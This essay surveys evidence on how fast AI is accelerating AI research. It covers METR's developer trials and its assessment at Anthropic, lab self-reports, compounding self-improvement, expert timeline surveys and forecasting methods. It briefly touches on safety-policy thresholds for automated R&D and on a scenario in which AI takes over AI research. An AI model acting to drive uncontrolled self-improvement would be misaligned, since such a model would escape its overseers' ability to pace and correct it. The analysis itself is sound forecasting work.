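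In August 2025 METR began a larger trial with 57 developers, ten of them from the original group, and it reported the data in February 2026. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI and the newcomers 4% less, but both 95% intervals included no effect. METR did not trust either figure. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. Some participants ran several AI agents at once, which made it hard to measure how long each task took.

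Holding back tasks from the trial makes AI look less useful than it is. Suppose AI halves the time for a third of a developer's tasks and makes no difference to the others. If she holds back those tasks, the trial will show no benefit from AI. METR thought that developers probably gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, but decided to change the design of the experiment before estimating how much.

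Programming trials, however well designed, don't test whether AI can choose a research question, design a fair test of it and judge the result. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished conference papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers, using GPT-5.6 Sol, had a similar outcome. Two papers are a small sample, and people can be harsh judges of work on their own questions, but the agents failed at the part of research that the programming trials never tested.

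### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the closest outsiders have come to measuring acceleration inside an AI laboratory. METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and published their findings on 5 November. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined staff surveys, headcount, records of training computation and benchmark scores for unreleased models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment but could use Anthropic's models for free.

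The main published measure is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The AECI scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR used this measure and evidence it could not publish to estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. The estimate covers only tasks with clear instructions and an answer that someone can check.

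METR warns that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025, the baseline for the ratio, may have been unusually slow, which would make a normal year look like an acceleration. The ratio drops to 1.4 when models from all developers are included. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other defensible ways of analysing the scores gave results from 1.1 to 2.9.

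Three of the models behind the 1.9 estimate were unreleased. The Indian Express gives their codenames as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, and reports that Anthropic finished training them between July and October. The estimate is lower without the newest models. Anthropic's technical document for Haiku 5.5 had put the acceleration at 1.7, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The equivalent document for Opus 5.5 had put it at 1.5 or more six weeks before METR's report, according to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

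It makes sense to include unreleased models because laboratories use them internally before the public can, so a trend based on public models partly measures the company's release schedule. But a trend over a single year has few points, and the last few strongly affect its slope. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a forum user redrew METR's chart and found that a sudden jump with the larger Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one, also fitted the data quite well. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimates that Mythos Preview was more than eight months of progress ahead of Opus 4.6, which had come out two months earlier. Mythos's larger size could account for much of that jump, even if AI did not help design the model.

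| What goes into the estimate | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones | 1.9 |
| Anthropic's models as of the Haiku 5.5 document | 1.7 |
| Jump with Mythos, then a steeper slope | 1.63 after the jump |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |

All of these figures show some acceleration, and the lower ones are well short of a doubling.

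### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If Anthropic is now improving its models twice as fast as before, then without AI it would be improving them about 1.2 times as fast as before.

METR reached this figure largely by ruling out other causes. It is confident that faster growth in training computation was not responsible. Rodriguez argues in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that a burst of hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration but would not explain why it lasted. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors.) METR thinks that causes other than AI played a large part in late 2025, when the pace first picked up, and that AI became the main cause during 2026.

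Readers can't check this reasoning because Anthropic, which had the right to remove any non-public information, removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. This included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and METR's staff disagreed about what it showed. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the cuts make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help competitors go faster too. He promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis in the following weeks.

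The blogger nostalgebraist offers the best alternative explanation in the comment thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024–present). OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company started training them to reason at length. Nobody credited coding agents for that, because the agents of 2024 were too weak. Anthropic's models showed no such speedup in 2024 but showed a similar one in late 2025, so Anthropic may have got the benefit of large-scale reasoning training a year after OpenAI did.

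This explanation fits the public data well. Each company has had one doubling, and Epoch AI's index for the whole industry has risen at a roughly constant rate since it accelerated in 2024. If AI had doubled the pace at several laboratories over the past year, the industry's best scores should have started to climb faster again, unless the extra progress is in models that haven't been released. METR had data on Anthropic's reasoning training, so it may have seen evidence that rules the explanation out. The evidence Anthropic allowed METR to publish supports the faster pace fairly well, but the 80% is a guess by informed people.

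### What the laboratories report about themselves

Anthropic has published several figures on how far it has automated its own work. *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, but adds that this "is almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its software. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude succeeded 76% of the time on the hardest and vaguest coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months.

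In another test, each new model has to make a piece of training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. This is a better measure than lines of code, because timing the code shows whether it improved. But the test covers one narrow skill, and a laboratory's own training code would become 52 times as fast only if it were as badly tuned to begin with as the test code. No outsider has audited any of these figures.

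In September 2026 Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic based the estimate on ratings by its own models. It also reported in September that it had not found a sustained doubling in the pace of progress. Both findings can be true because the work Claude led may not be the work that limits the pace.

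Anthropic's public position was also more confident than its private one. In its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its speed. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below a doubling and it thought a higher figure was plausible. METR calculated from one of the private indicators that progress was 1.97 times as fast.

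The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at a doubling. The threshold is met if progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considered it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed an early-warning threshold, though it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. Anthropic has since told prospective shareholders that it may meet the doubling threshold imminently.

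OpenAI's figures on how often its agents finish researchers' tasks measure actual research more closely than a count of lines of code does. In September, Naam read these figures as flat, but the November edition shows a steep rise.

### Why METR discounted the twelvefold gain

In informal Slack polls in October, Anthropic staff using the company's most capable internal model estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive. This was double the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. Infobae reports that METR considered these answers very weak evidence, because staff answered with little thought and because individual productivity gains are not the same as gains for the whole company.

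METR (2026) had made similar objections in May, when it reviewed a survey that Anthropic had used in an earlier risk report. It found the sample too small and the answer options too coarse. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR cited its own research on how badly people judge such questions.

It is also unclear what respondents mean by "12 times". Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes a strict definition for an earlier claim of a fourfold gain. The claim is true only if Anthropic would be just as happy to have no AI but technical staff who did four hours of work in every hour, including meetings and thinking. The article considers it very unlikely that Anthropic's AI was that useful. An engineer who asks an agent for eleven extra charts may honestly report twelve times the output, though she would never have made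 those charts by hand and might not miss them.

### From faster researchers to faster progress

Even an accurate figure for individual gains would overstate the effect on progress. Suppose a researcher spends half her week writing code and half waiting for experiments to run. An assistant that makes her coding ten times as fast cuts the time for the week's work by 45%, so she gets through about 1.8 times as much. An infinitely fast assistant would only double her output, because the experiments would take just as long.

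Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works through the same problem for a whole laboratory. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version. A laboratory's models improve because it uses more training computation and because it finds better methods. If each contributes half of the progress and the growth in computation stays the same, methods must improve three times as fast to double the total:

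½ × 1 + ½ × 3 = 2

Finding better methods in turn takes both researchers' work and computation for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter about equally, which gives a simple formula:

pace of improvement in methods = √(researchers' work × computation for experiments)

With the same computation for experiments, researchers would have to do nine times as much work to make methods improve three times as fast. Cotra gives a range of four to nine times to allow for uncertainty about METR's figures. She then raises it to about ten because a laboratory that moves faster also uses up the easy ideas sooner.

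Cotra points out that ten is surprisingly close to the 12 that Anthropic's staff reported. By her formula, a 12-fold gain in researchers' work would make methods improve about 3.5 times as fast and overall progress about 2.2 times as fast. So the staff polls and METR's estimate could both be right.

The agreement is less impressive than it looks because it depends on an exponent that nobody has measured. The square root comes from assuming that researchers' work and experiments matter equally. If experiments matter twice as much, it becomes a cube root, and the same 12-fold gain makes methods improve 2.3 times as fast and overall progress only about 1.6 times as fast. The ease-of-ideas correction would lower both results.

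### Whether the acceleration feeds itself

Cotra thinks the acceleration could compound very quickly, and her article and METR's report led several forecasters to bring their dates forward. Whether it compounds depends on how much each new model speeds up research and how much harder the next one is to build. Suppose each generation of models lets a laboratory work 25% faster. If the next generation also takes 25% more work, every generation takes the same time to build. If it takes only 10% more work, each generation arrives in 12% less time than the one before, and progress keeps accelerating until another resource runs out.

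Bloom and his colleagues found that the work required in chip-making kept growing, so some increase in difficulty is almost certain, but its size is unknown. METR saw no sign of a shortage of ideas, data or computation that would stop further progress within 12 months. It has little confidence in this because its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as more information came in. Anthropic removed the details, along with other material.

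Future AECI scores should help settle the matter. According to dprkay, METR's trend for the past year is about 29 points a year. If better models speed up work on their successors by more than enough to offset its growing difficulty, that slope should keep rising through 2027. If Anthropic only had a delayed benefit from reasoning training, the slope should stay near 29 or fall back. METR saw hints that some growth rates had recently increased further, but one year of scores is too little to show whether the trend is accelerating or steady.

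## How AI researchers answer when asked for dates

In 1972 the Edinburgh AI researcher Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists how long it would take for a computing system to show intelligence "at adult human level". The options were five, ten, twenty, fifty and more than fifty years. Almost no one chose five or ten, and the rest split fairly evenly among the other three. The median answer was fifty years, or 2022.

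Michie didn't define adult human level, so two people with the same expectations could choose different answers. Each person also made a single choice, so someone who thought twenty years barely more likely than fifty would have given the same answer as someone who was certain of twenty.

Forty years later, Müller and Bostrom tried to correct both faults in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They defined high-level machine intelligence as a machine that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person, and asked for the years by which its chance of existing would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The median respondent gave a 50% chance by around 2040 to 2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. Most of the 170 respondents had attended a conference on the theory of AI or on AGI, and people who attend AGI conferences probably expect AGI sooner than their colleagues do.

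### Four rounds of one survey

AI Impacts reduced this problem by writing to everyone it could reach who had recently published at leading AI conferences. It has asked nearly the same questions four times. Its version of HLMI, which covers every task, is harder to achieve than Müller and Bostrom's.

| Round | Respondents | Response rate | Even odds of HLMI | Wait from the survey year | Even odds of full automation of labour |
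|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 45 years | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | about 37 years | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 24 years | 2116 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 18 years | 2098 |

The first two rounds drew on two machine-learning conferences, and the later two on six venues. The wider invitation alone could have changed the dates, but Grace and colleagues found that researchers from the four new venues answered much like those from the original two.

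For the 2022 round, the later paper gives 2060, while AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* gave 2059, probably because of rounding. The same post describes the forecast as about eight years shorter than in 2016, because the expected wait fell from 45 years to 37. Six of those eight years had passed between the surveys, so the date itself moved only two years earlier. Over the whole series, the expected wait fell by 27 years, of which eight had passed, so researchers moved the date 19 years earlier.

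Nearly all of that change came after the summer of 2022. ChatGPT came out between the second and third rounds, and the answers can't show whether researchers learned something from it or were caught up in the general excitement. Mere excitement would probably have faded by December 2024, but in that round the date moved another five years earlier.

AI Impacts surveyed researchers in December 2024 and, according to Portfolio, published the results more than 18 months later, in September 2026. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* calls the survey the largest of its time, although the 2023 round had more respondents. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 replies and dropped 472 of them, mainly because it had invited those people by mistake. When the researchers answered, they had seen o1, OpenAI's first model trained to reason at length,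 but not the Olympiad gold medals of 2025 or anything that followed. The 2042 date therefore shows what researchers thought at the end of 2024, but it is a poor guide to their current views.

### How three answers become one date

AI Impacts words every question about dates in two ways and gives each respondent one of them at random. In the fixed-probabilities version, respondents say how many years it will take for the chance of a milestone to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. In the fixed-years version, they say how likely the milestone is within a given number of years, usually 10, 20 or 50.

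If people had firm probabilities in mind, the two versions would give the same result. In 2023, Grace and colleagues found that people given fixed probabilities put even odds of HLMI 17 years away, while people given fixed years put them 34 years away. If AI Impacts had used only one version, the headline date would have been about 2040 with fixed probabilities or about 2057 with fixed years. That 17-year gap is wider than the 13-year shift between the 2022 and 2023 rounds. The shift is still real, because AI Impacts used both wordings in both rounds, and even the later 2023 result was earlier than the combined result for 2022.

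One possible reason for the difference is that people dislike giving high probabilities to anything happening soon. A researcher might say "17 years" when asked how long it will take for a milestone to have a 50% chance of being reached, but hesitate to give it more than a 40% chance when asked about the next 20 years. It isn't obvious that either answer is what she believes.

The gamma curve that AI Impacts fits to each person's three answers has two adjustable numbers, so it usually can't pass exactly through all three points. It also always rises to 100% eventually, so it can't level off at 70% for a researcher who thinks there is a 30% chance that machines will never reach the milestone. The curve instead represents her doubt as a chance that they will reach it very late.

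AI Impacts then averages the curves. Suppose that after the fitting, three invented researchers have these chances of a milestone arriving by each year:

| By | Amara | Ben | Chloe | Average of the three | Middle of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 40% | 20% | 0% | 20% | 20% |
| 2040 | 60% | 50% | 1% | 37% | 50% |
| 2050 | 75% | 70% | 5% | 50% | 70% |
| 2060 | 85% | 80% | 10% | 58% | 80% |

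The group's average probability reaches one half in 2050, but its median reaches one half in 2040. The same forecasts give dates ten years apart because Chloe's probabilities are low. If she alone lowered them further, the average would reach one half even later, but the median would not change.

Averaging is better if any of the three may be right, because it still gives weight to Chloe's view. The average gives a 42% chance that the milestone won't have arrived by 2060, compared with 20% for the middle value. The middle value is safer if Chloe may have misread the question. Adamczewski compared both methods on the real answers from 2023.

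The 2016 results show a similar difference. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) gives median answers for full automation of labour of 50 years for a 10% chance, 100 years for a 50% chance and 200 years for a 90% chance. The median answer for a 50% chance was therefore 2116, but the averaged curve reached 50% in 2136. Part of the 20-year gap comes from the question's wording, because the averaged curve also includes people who answered the fixed-years version.

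### Every task by 2042, every job by 2098

The oddest result in the series is that researchers expect full automation of labour long after HLMI. The gap was 75 years in 2016, 104 in 2022, 69 in 2023 and 56 in 2024. Taken literally, the definitions imply that full automation should come no later than HLMI. A job is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people can also do every job.

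AI Impacts randomly assigned the two questions to different people, so the gap doesn't mean that any one researcher gave contradictory answers. Because the two groups differed only by chance, the questions themselves must have produced most of the gap.

Grace and colleagues don't know why the gap exists, but they point out two differences in how they asked the questions. One is that only the HLMI question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. This can't explain much of the gap unless researchers consider a war or another catastrophe very likely and think it would delay AI by many decades.

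The other difference looks more promising as an explanation. Before answering about full automation, people had to estimate when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just pictured a midwife at work will probably give a later date than someone who has only read a sentence about "every task". AI Impacts could test this by asking some people the HLMI question after the same list of jobs.

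Respondents may also have read "every task" loosely and imagined a very capable computer program. If so, 2042 is a forecast for something closer to AGI than to HLMI, and respondents took only the question about full automation literally.

In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues also used a third, indirect method, asking respondents how far their own area had moved towards human-level performance since they began working in it. An area that had covered a third of the distance in ten years would need another twenty at the same rate. The median projection was 19 years, much closer to the 24 years for HLMI than to the 93 years for full automation. This somewhat supports the earlier date, but it relies on researchers knowing how much of the distance remains, which is the assumption that Dreyfus attacked as the first-step fallacy. The calculation also ignores acceleration, although 60% of respondents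 had seen faster progress in the second half of their careers and only 17% in the first.

Adamczewski proposes combining the answers to both questions. For the 2023 data, this gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. He prefers to report the range from 2048 to 2103 rather than any single year. The range is less misleading than "2047" because it includes the disagreement that the wording creates. The 50% date of 2073 is less useful, because if only one group understood the question, it mixes that group's forecasts with answers based on a misunderstanding.

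Surveying more researchers would not solve the problem of question wording. It narrows the confidence interval, which shows only how much the result might change with a different sample of researchers. The 2023 round had a narrower interval than the 2022 round because more people answered, and Grace and colleagues warn that the respondents' predictions had not converged.

### Nearer milestones

The surveys also ask about specific tasks and jobs. In 2023 each respondent received four of 39 tasks, so about 250 people estimated each one.

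| Milestone | Round | Even odds by |
|---|---|---|
| Translate text as well as a fluent amateur | 2016 | 2024 |
| Write a good high-school history essay | 2016 | 2026 |
| Drive a truck better and more cheaply than a person | 2016 | 2027 |
| Build a payment-processing website from scratch | 2023 | 2028 or earlier |
| Fine-tune a language model without help | 2023 | 2028 or earlier |
| Prove theorems fit for a top mathematics journal | 2023 | about 2045 |
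| Solve a famous open problem in mathematics | 2023 | about 2050 |

VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* gives the two mathematics dates as 22 and 27 years away. Researchers expected 33 of the 39 tasks to become feasible within ten years, so advanced mathematics stood out as unusually hard.

The forecasts in the last row and the HLMI forecasts depend little on one another. In 2023, researchers expected machines to do every task better than people by 2047, and to solve a famous open mathematics problem by 2050. In the 2024 round, the HLMI forecast moved earlier, to 2042, but by Todd's account the forecast for the mathematics problem moved later, to about 2054. A problem could in principle remain unsolved for twelve years after machines become better than every mathematician, but it's hard to believe that many respondents had this in mind. They probably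 answered each question separately. Only a few hundred people answered about each task, so the change from 2050 to 2054 may also be due to chance.

Between 2022 and 2023, researchers' forecasts for specific tasks changed much less than their forecast for HLMI, which moved 13 years earlier. Grace and colleagues found that the expected dates for the 32 tasks included in both surveys moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 of them moved later. Part of the difference arises because tasks that were already expected soon could not move 13 years earlier. Even so, researchers don't seem to have arrived at their HLMI date by combining their forecasts for particular tasks.

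Since 2016, the forecast dates for 15 of the 18 tasks in the original survey have moved later, but this doesn't necessarily show growing pessimism, because the method can't put a milestone in the past. AI Impacts kept asking about tasks even when machines had arguably done them already, and the gamma distribution starts at zero, so every task gets a future date. If researchers thought in both 2016 and 2023 that a task was two years away, their forecast would have moved from 2018 to 2025 without anyone becoming more pessimistic about how long the remaining work would take. Such a shift may mean that the task took longer than they had expected, or that they disagreed about whether it was done.

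### Other definitions and a question about methods

Baobao Zhang and colleagues repeated parts of the 2016 survey in 2019 with 296 researchers. They used an easier target, machines that could do at least 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. The researchers' combined forecast gave a 50% chance of this by 2060, almost the same date as the 2016 forecast for all tasks. AI Impacts warns in its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) that much of the 2019 data isn't directly comparable because many questions had changed. Still, dropping the hardest tenth of tasks should have made the date much earlier. Either researchers had become more pessimistic by 2019 or many of them gave a date for "human-level AI" without weighing the details of the definition.

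In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a leading scientific society, published a panel report that included a survey. Of the 475 respondents, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI). Journalists often cited this result as a forecast that AGI was far away, but the question was about methods, not dates.

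In a smaller and more recent poll, run by Cybernews in October 2026, 52.4% of respondents said that AGI needed a fundamental breakthrough, 19.4% thought current methods were enough, and 26.2% thought they might be, according to Playtech. But 66% said that AGI already existed or would arrive within five years. Since 52.4% and 66% add up to more than 100%, at least 18% of respondents must have thought that AGI needed a breakthrough and that the breakthrough had already happened or would happen within five years.

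The meaning of "current approaches" also changes over time. In 2024, many people would have understood the phrase as training ever larger models to predict text. Researchers who agreed on every technical fact could still disagree about whether the training that made models reason at length was a new method or more of the old one.

### Asking a panel what the panel will think

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes LEAP, a monthly survey run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Each month the institute surveys the same kinds of expert, including computer scientists, economists and technologists, and compares their answers with the general public's. It also surveys superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate forecasts.

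Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* includes forecasts that anyone can check against public results. In April and May 2026, respondents forecast when a model would complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success. The median expert said 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the median member of the public 2037. The three groups were much closer on the longest 80% time horizon by the end of 2026, all giving between 3 and 3.5 hours, but METR's new results exceeded that range before the survey closed.

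Forecasts about AGI are harder to settle, because nobody can look up whether it exists. The institute uses a demanding definition, AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, and has the panel decide whether it has been met. The median forecast was an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming it arrives by then, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

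News reports can easily turn this into "experts expect AGI in 2050", which leaves out the condition. A person who held both of the experts' median views would give AGI a 40% chance by 2050:

0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4

Her unconditional median would be later than the conditional date, because her overall chance would reach 50% only when the conditional forecast reached 62.5%.

LEAP's experts may be more cautious than those surveyed by AI Impacts, since they gave 2050 rather than 2042 despite answering over a year later, when AI was far more capable. But the gap may also reflect differences between the questions. LEAP's definition leaves out physical work, which should make its date earlier, while a majority of panellists must agree, which should make it later. Some panellists may keep raising their standard for AGI as machines improve, and a forecaster who expects that will give a late date even if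 she thinks the technology is close.

When the institute launched the panel, it publicly misreported the answers to a question about what other panellists would say. The question described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030 and asked what share of panellists would choose each description as the best match. *Introducing LEAP* reported that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance and the slow one 28%. A reader objected, on the forum where the institute had posted its summary, that the share of panellists expected to choose a scenario is not the same as the chance of that scenario happening.

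Two forecasters can both expect 23% of a panel to call progress by 2030 rapid, yet give rapid progress very different probabilities. Suppose one is sure that progress will be moderate, and that 23% of the panel will call it rapid anyway. She answers 23%, although she gives the rapid scenario almost no chance. The other thinks there is a 23% chance of progress so fast that every panellist will call it rapid, and a 77% chance that none will. His expected share is also 23%, but in his case it equals the probability he gives to rapid progress.

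The institute corrected its wording so that the figures referred to the share of panellists. It can still defend the question, because a vague scenario needs some judge and a panel's votes can at least be counted. But each forecast then mixes a view about AI with a view about colleagues.

Experts on the panel also disagree with one another and with people outside it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that the median expert expected AI to be comparable to a "technology of the century" by 2040. Portfolio reports that the public expected less progress than the experts in 71% of the forecasts. For instance, the experts expected generative AI to assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, while the median member of the public expected 10%. The median expert expected considerably less progress than the heads of the leading laboratories did.

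### Who answers

The response rate to AI Impacts' surveys has fallen in every round, from 21% to 10%. One reader of Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), a forum post about the 2023 results, argued in a comment that researchers unconcerned about AI's risks may have ignored the invitation, and that they would have answered differently.

When so few people reply, the survey's average can be far from the average of everyone asked. Suppose the tenth who reply give HLMI a 50% chance by 2042 on average, and the other nine-tenths would have said 30%. The true average would then be 32%. Trusting the result therefore requires evidence that the people who answer resemble those who don't.

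AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives considerable such evidence for 2023. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and AI Impacts paid people to take part, which should attract some who have no strong opinion about AI's future. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% finished the survey. The 15% response rate is also ordinary for a survey this large, and a comparable survey of AI researchers got only 4%.

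AI Impacts also looked up details of people who hadn't replied. Women were about two-thirds as likely to take part as invited researchers in general, but they made up roughly a tenth of those invited, so their lower response rate can't have changed the results much. Researchers who had taken their first degree in Asia were 84% as likely to take part. They expected HLMI sooner than those who had studied in North America, by more than 40 years in the 2016 round, so a balanced sample would probably have given a slightly earlier date. These checks make a large bias from nationality or sex unlikely. They are weaker evidence about bias from opinions, because nobody can look up what a person who ignored the survey thinks about AI. AI Impacts recommends treating the forecasts as rough estimates.

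The survey's most important missing respondents are researchers at frontier laboratories. They use new models months before outsiders do, so they know things that most respondents don't. Many also own shares in their employers and chose to work there because they expected AI to advance quickly. Including more of them would probably make the survey's dates earlier, partly because they are better informed and partly because of their financial interests and prior expectations.

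## Forecasts built from trends and models

Unlike most survey answers, a forecast from a trend or a model sets out its reasoning in steps, so a reader who doubts one step can change it and see how far the forecast date moves. Forecasters have used four main methods: counting how long researchers have tried without success, comparing computers with brains, extending the results of recent AI systems, and simulating how AI systems speed up the research that produces them.

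### Base rates from earlier research goals

In *Semi-Informative Priors over AI Timelines* (2021), Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, tried to forecast AGI, which he defined as programs that could do virtually any cognitive task as well as a person, for no more money. He imagined someone who knew only that researchers had been trying to build AGI since 1956 and hadn't succeeded.

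He looked at how often researchers reach other ambitious goals, including famous conjectures in mathematics, and settled on a chance of about 1 in 300 for the first year of trying. Each failed year then lowers the chance slightly. If p is the first-year chance and n the number of failed years, the chance of success in the next year is:

1 / (1/p + n)

At the end of 2020, after 64 years without success, this method gives a 1 in 364 chance of success in the following year and about a 4% chance by 2036. Davidson also tried counting researchers or computation instead of years. Both had been growing quickly, which raised the estimate, and his central estimate was about 8% by 2036.

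The method's weakest assumption is that past failure is the only relevant evidence. ChatGPT and the Olympiad gold medals arrived between 2021 and 2025, but the formula counts those years as five more failures and lowers the annual chance of success to 1 in 369. The method is a reasonable starting point for someone who has no idea how close the goal is, but it becomes less useful as they learn more.

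### Computing power and the brain

In 1988 Hans Moravec estimated how many operations per second the brain performs, worked out when computers would match that rate, and predicted AGI in 2010. In 1999 he moved the date to 2040. Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg used similar reasoning around 2000 and predicted AGI in the late 2020s, according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025).

Cotra's 2020 biological anchors report estimated how much computation it would take to train a machine as capable as a person. One possible answer is the roughly 10²⁴ operations that a brain performs by the age of 32, at 10¹⁵ operations a second. Another is the computation performed by every nervous system over the whole of evolution, roughly 10⁴¹ operations. Cotra spread her probability over several such anchors. She then forecast how much developers would spend on training, how many operations a dollar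 would buy and how much algorithmic progress would reduce the number of operations needed. Her median date for when developers could afford the required computation was 2050.

The two anchors differ by a factor of 10¹⁷, so the choice between them affects the calculation more than anything else. GPT-4 probably took more than 10²⁵ operations to train, well above the first anchor, yet it could not do most jobs. Cotra had allowed for machines that learn less efficiently than children, but guessed how much less efficient they would be.

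Davidson later kept the anchors and added the effect of AI on research. His model originally gave 2040. With newer data it gives the late 2020s or early 2030s, because computation and algorithms have improved faster than he expected. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* rates the track record of brain comparisons as surprisingly good. That seems generous, because Moravec's first date passed 16 years ago and the dates from Kurzweil and Legg are only now arriving.

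### Extending a trend

Direct extrapolation leaves the brain out. It needs a measured starting point, a growth rate and a threshold. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours, and a working month is about 167 hours. Getting from one to the other takes this many doublings:

log₂(167 / 12) ≈ 3.8

| Time per doubling | Months needed | One-month horizon reached |
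|---|---|---|
| 89 days (METR, models since 2024) | 11 | January 2027 |
| 4 months | 15 | May 2027 |
| 207 days (METR, 2019 to 2025) | 26 | April 2028 |

The starting point is also uncertain. METR's interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon runs from 5 to 66 hours. If the horizon doubles every 89 days, models would reach a month-long horizon in 15 months starting from 5 hours, or in 4 months starting from 66 hours.

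The threshold is the hardest part to set. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years. Its timelines model required an estimate of the 80% horizon a "superhuman coder" would need. Working from the same graph, one of the group's two main forecasters chose a month and a half and the other chose ten years. These estimates differ by 6.3 doublings, or about two years at four months per doubling.

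Extrapolation can also be applied to series that have little to do with ability, such as revenue. At the end of 2025, the combined revenue of the leading AI companies was about $20 billion a year and growing about fourfold annually. If that continued, it would reach $100 trillion, roughly the size of the world economy, around the end of 2031. The group admits there is something silly about this calculation but still gives it some weight.

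### Why scores need log-odds

Benchmark scores cannot double for ever, because they stop at 100%. A forecaster can get round this by converting a score p into log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds of success:

L = ln(p / (1 − p))

A rise from 2% to 4% adds 0.71 to L, about as much as a rise from 10% to 20%, which adds 0.81. A rise from 10% to 12% adds only 0.20, although it is two percentage points, like the rise from 2% to 4%.

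Suppose a model scores 2% in one year and its successor scores 4% in the next. The table continues the trend in three ways.

| Year | Add 2 points a year | Double every year | Add 0.71 to the log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6% | 8% | 8% |
| 4 | 8% | 16% | 15% |
| 5 | 10% | 32% | 26% |
| 6 | 12% | 64% | 42% |
| 7 | 14% | 128% | 60% |
| 8 | 16% | 256% | 75% |

Doubling the score each year works while scores are low but eventually gives scores above 100%. Adding a fixed number of points each year takes much longer to exceed 100%, but it doesn't reach 50% until year 25, whereas the log-odds line passes 50% between years 6 and 7.

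The best score on the hardest tier of FrontierMath rose from 5% in July 2025 to 19% in November. Extending that rise in percentage points gives 54% for September 2026, and extending it in log-odds gives 91%. The actual score was 97.6%. For March 2026, the percentage-point forecast was closer. It gives 33% and the log-odds forecast gives 51%, while the best model scored 38%. The benchmark still contained faulty problems in March, so the highest achievable score was probably below 100%.

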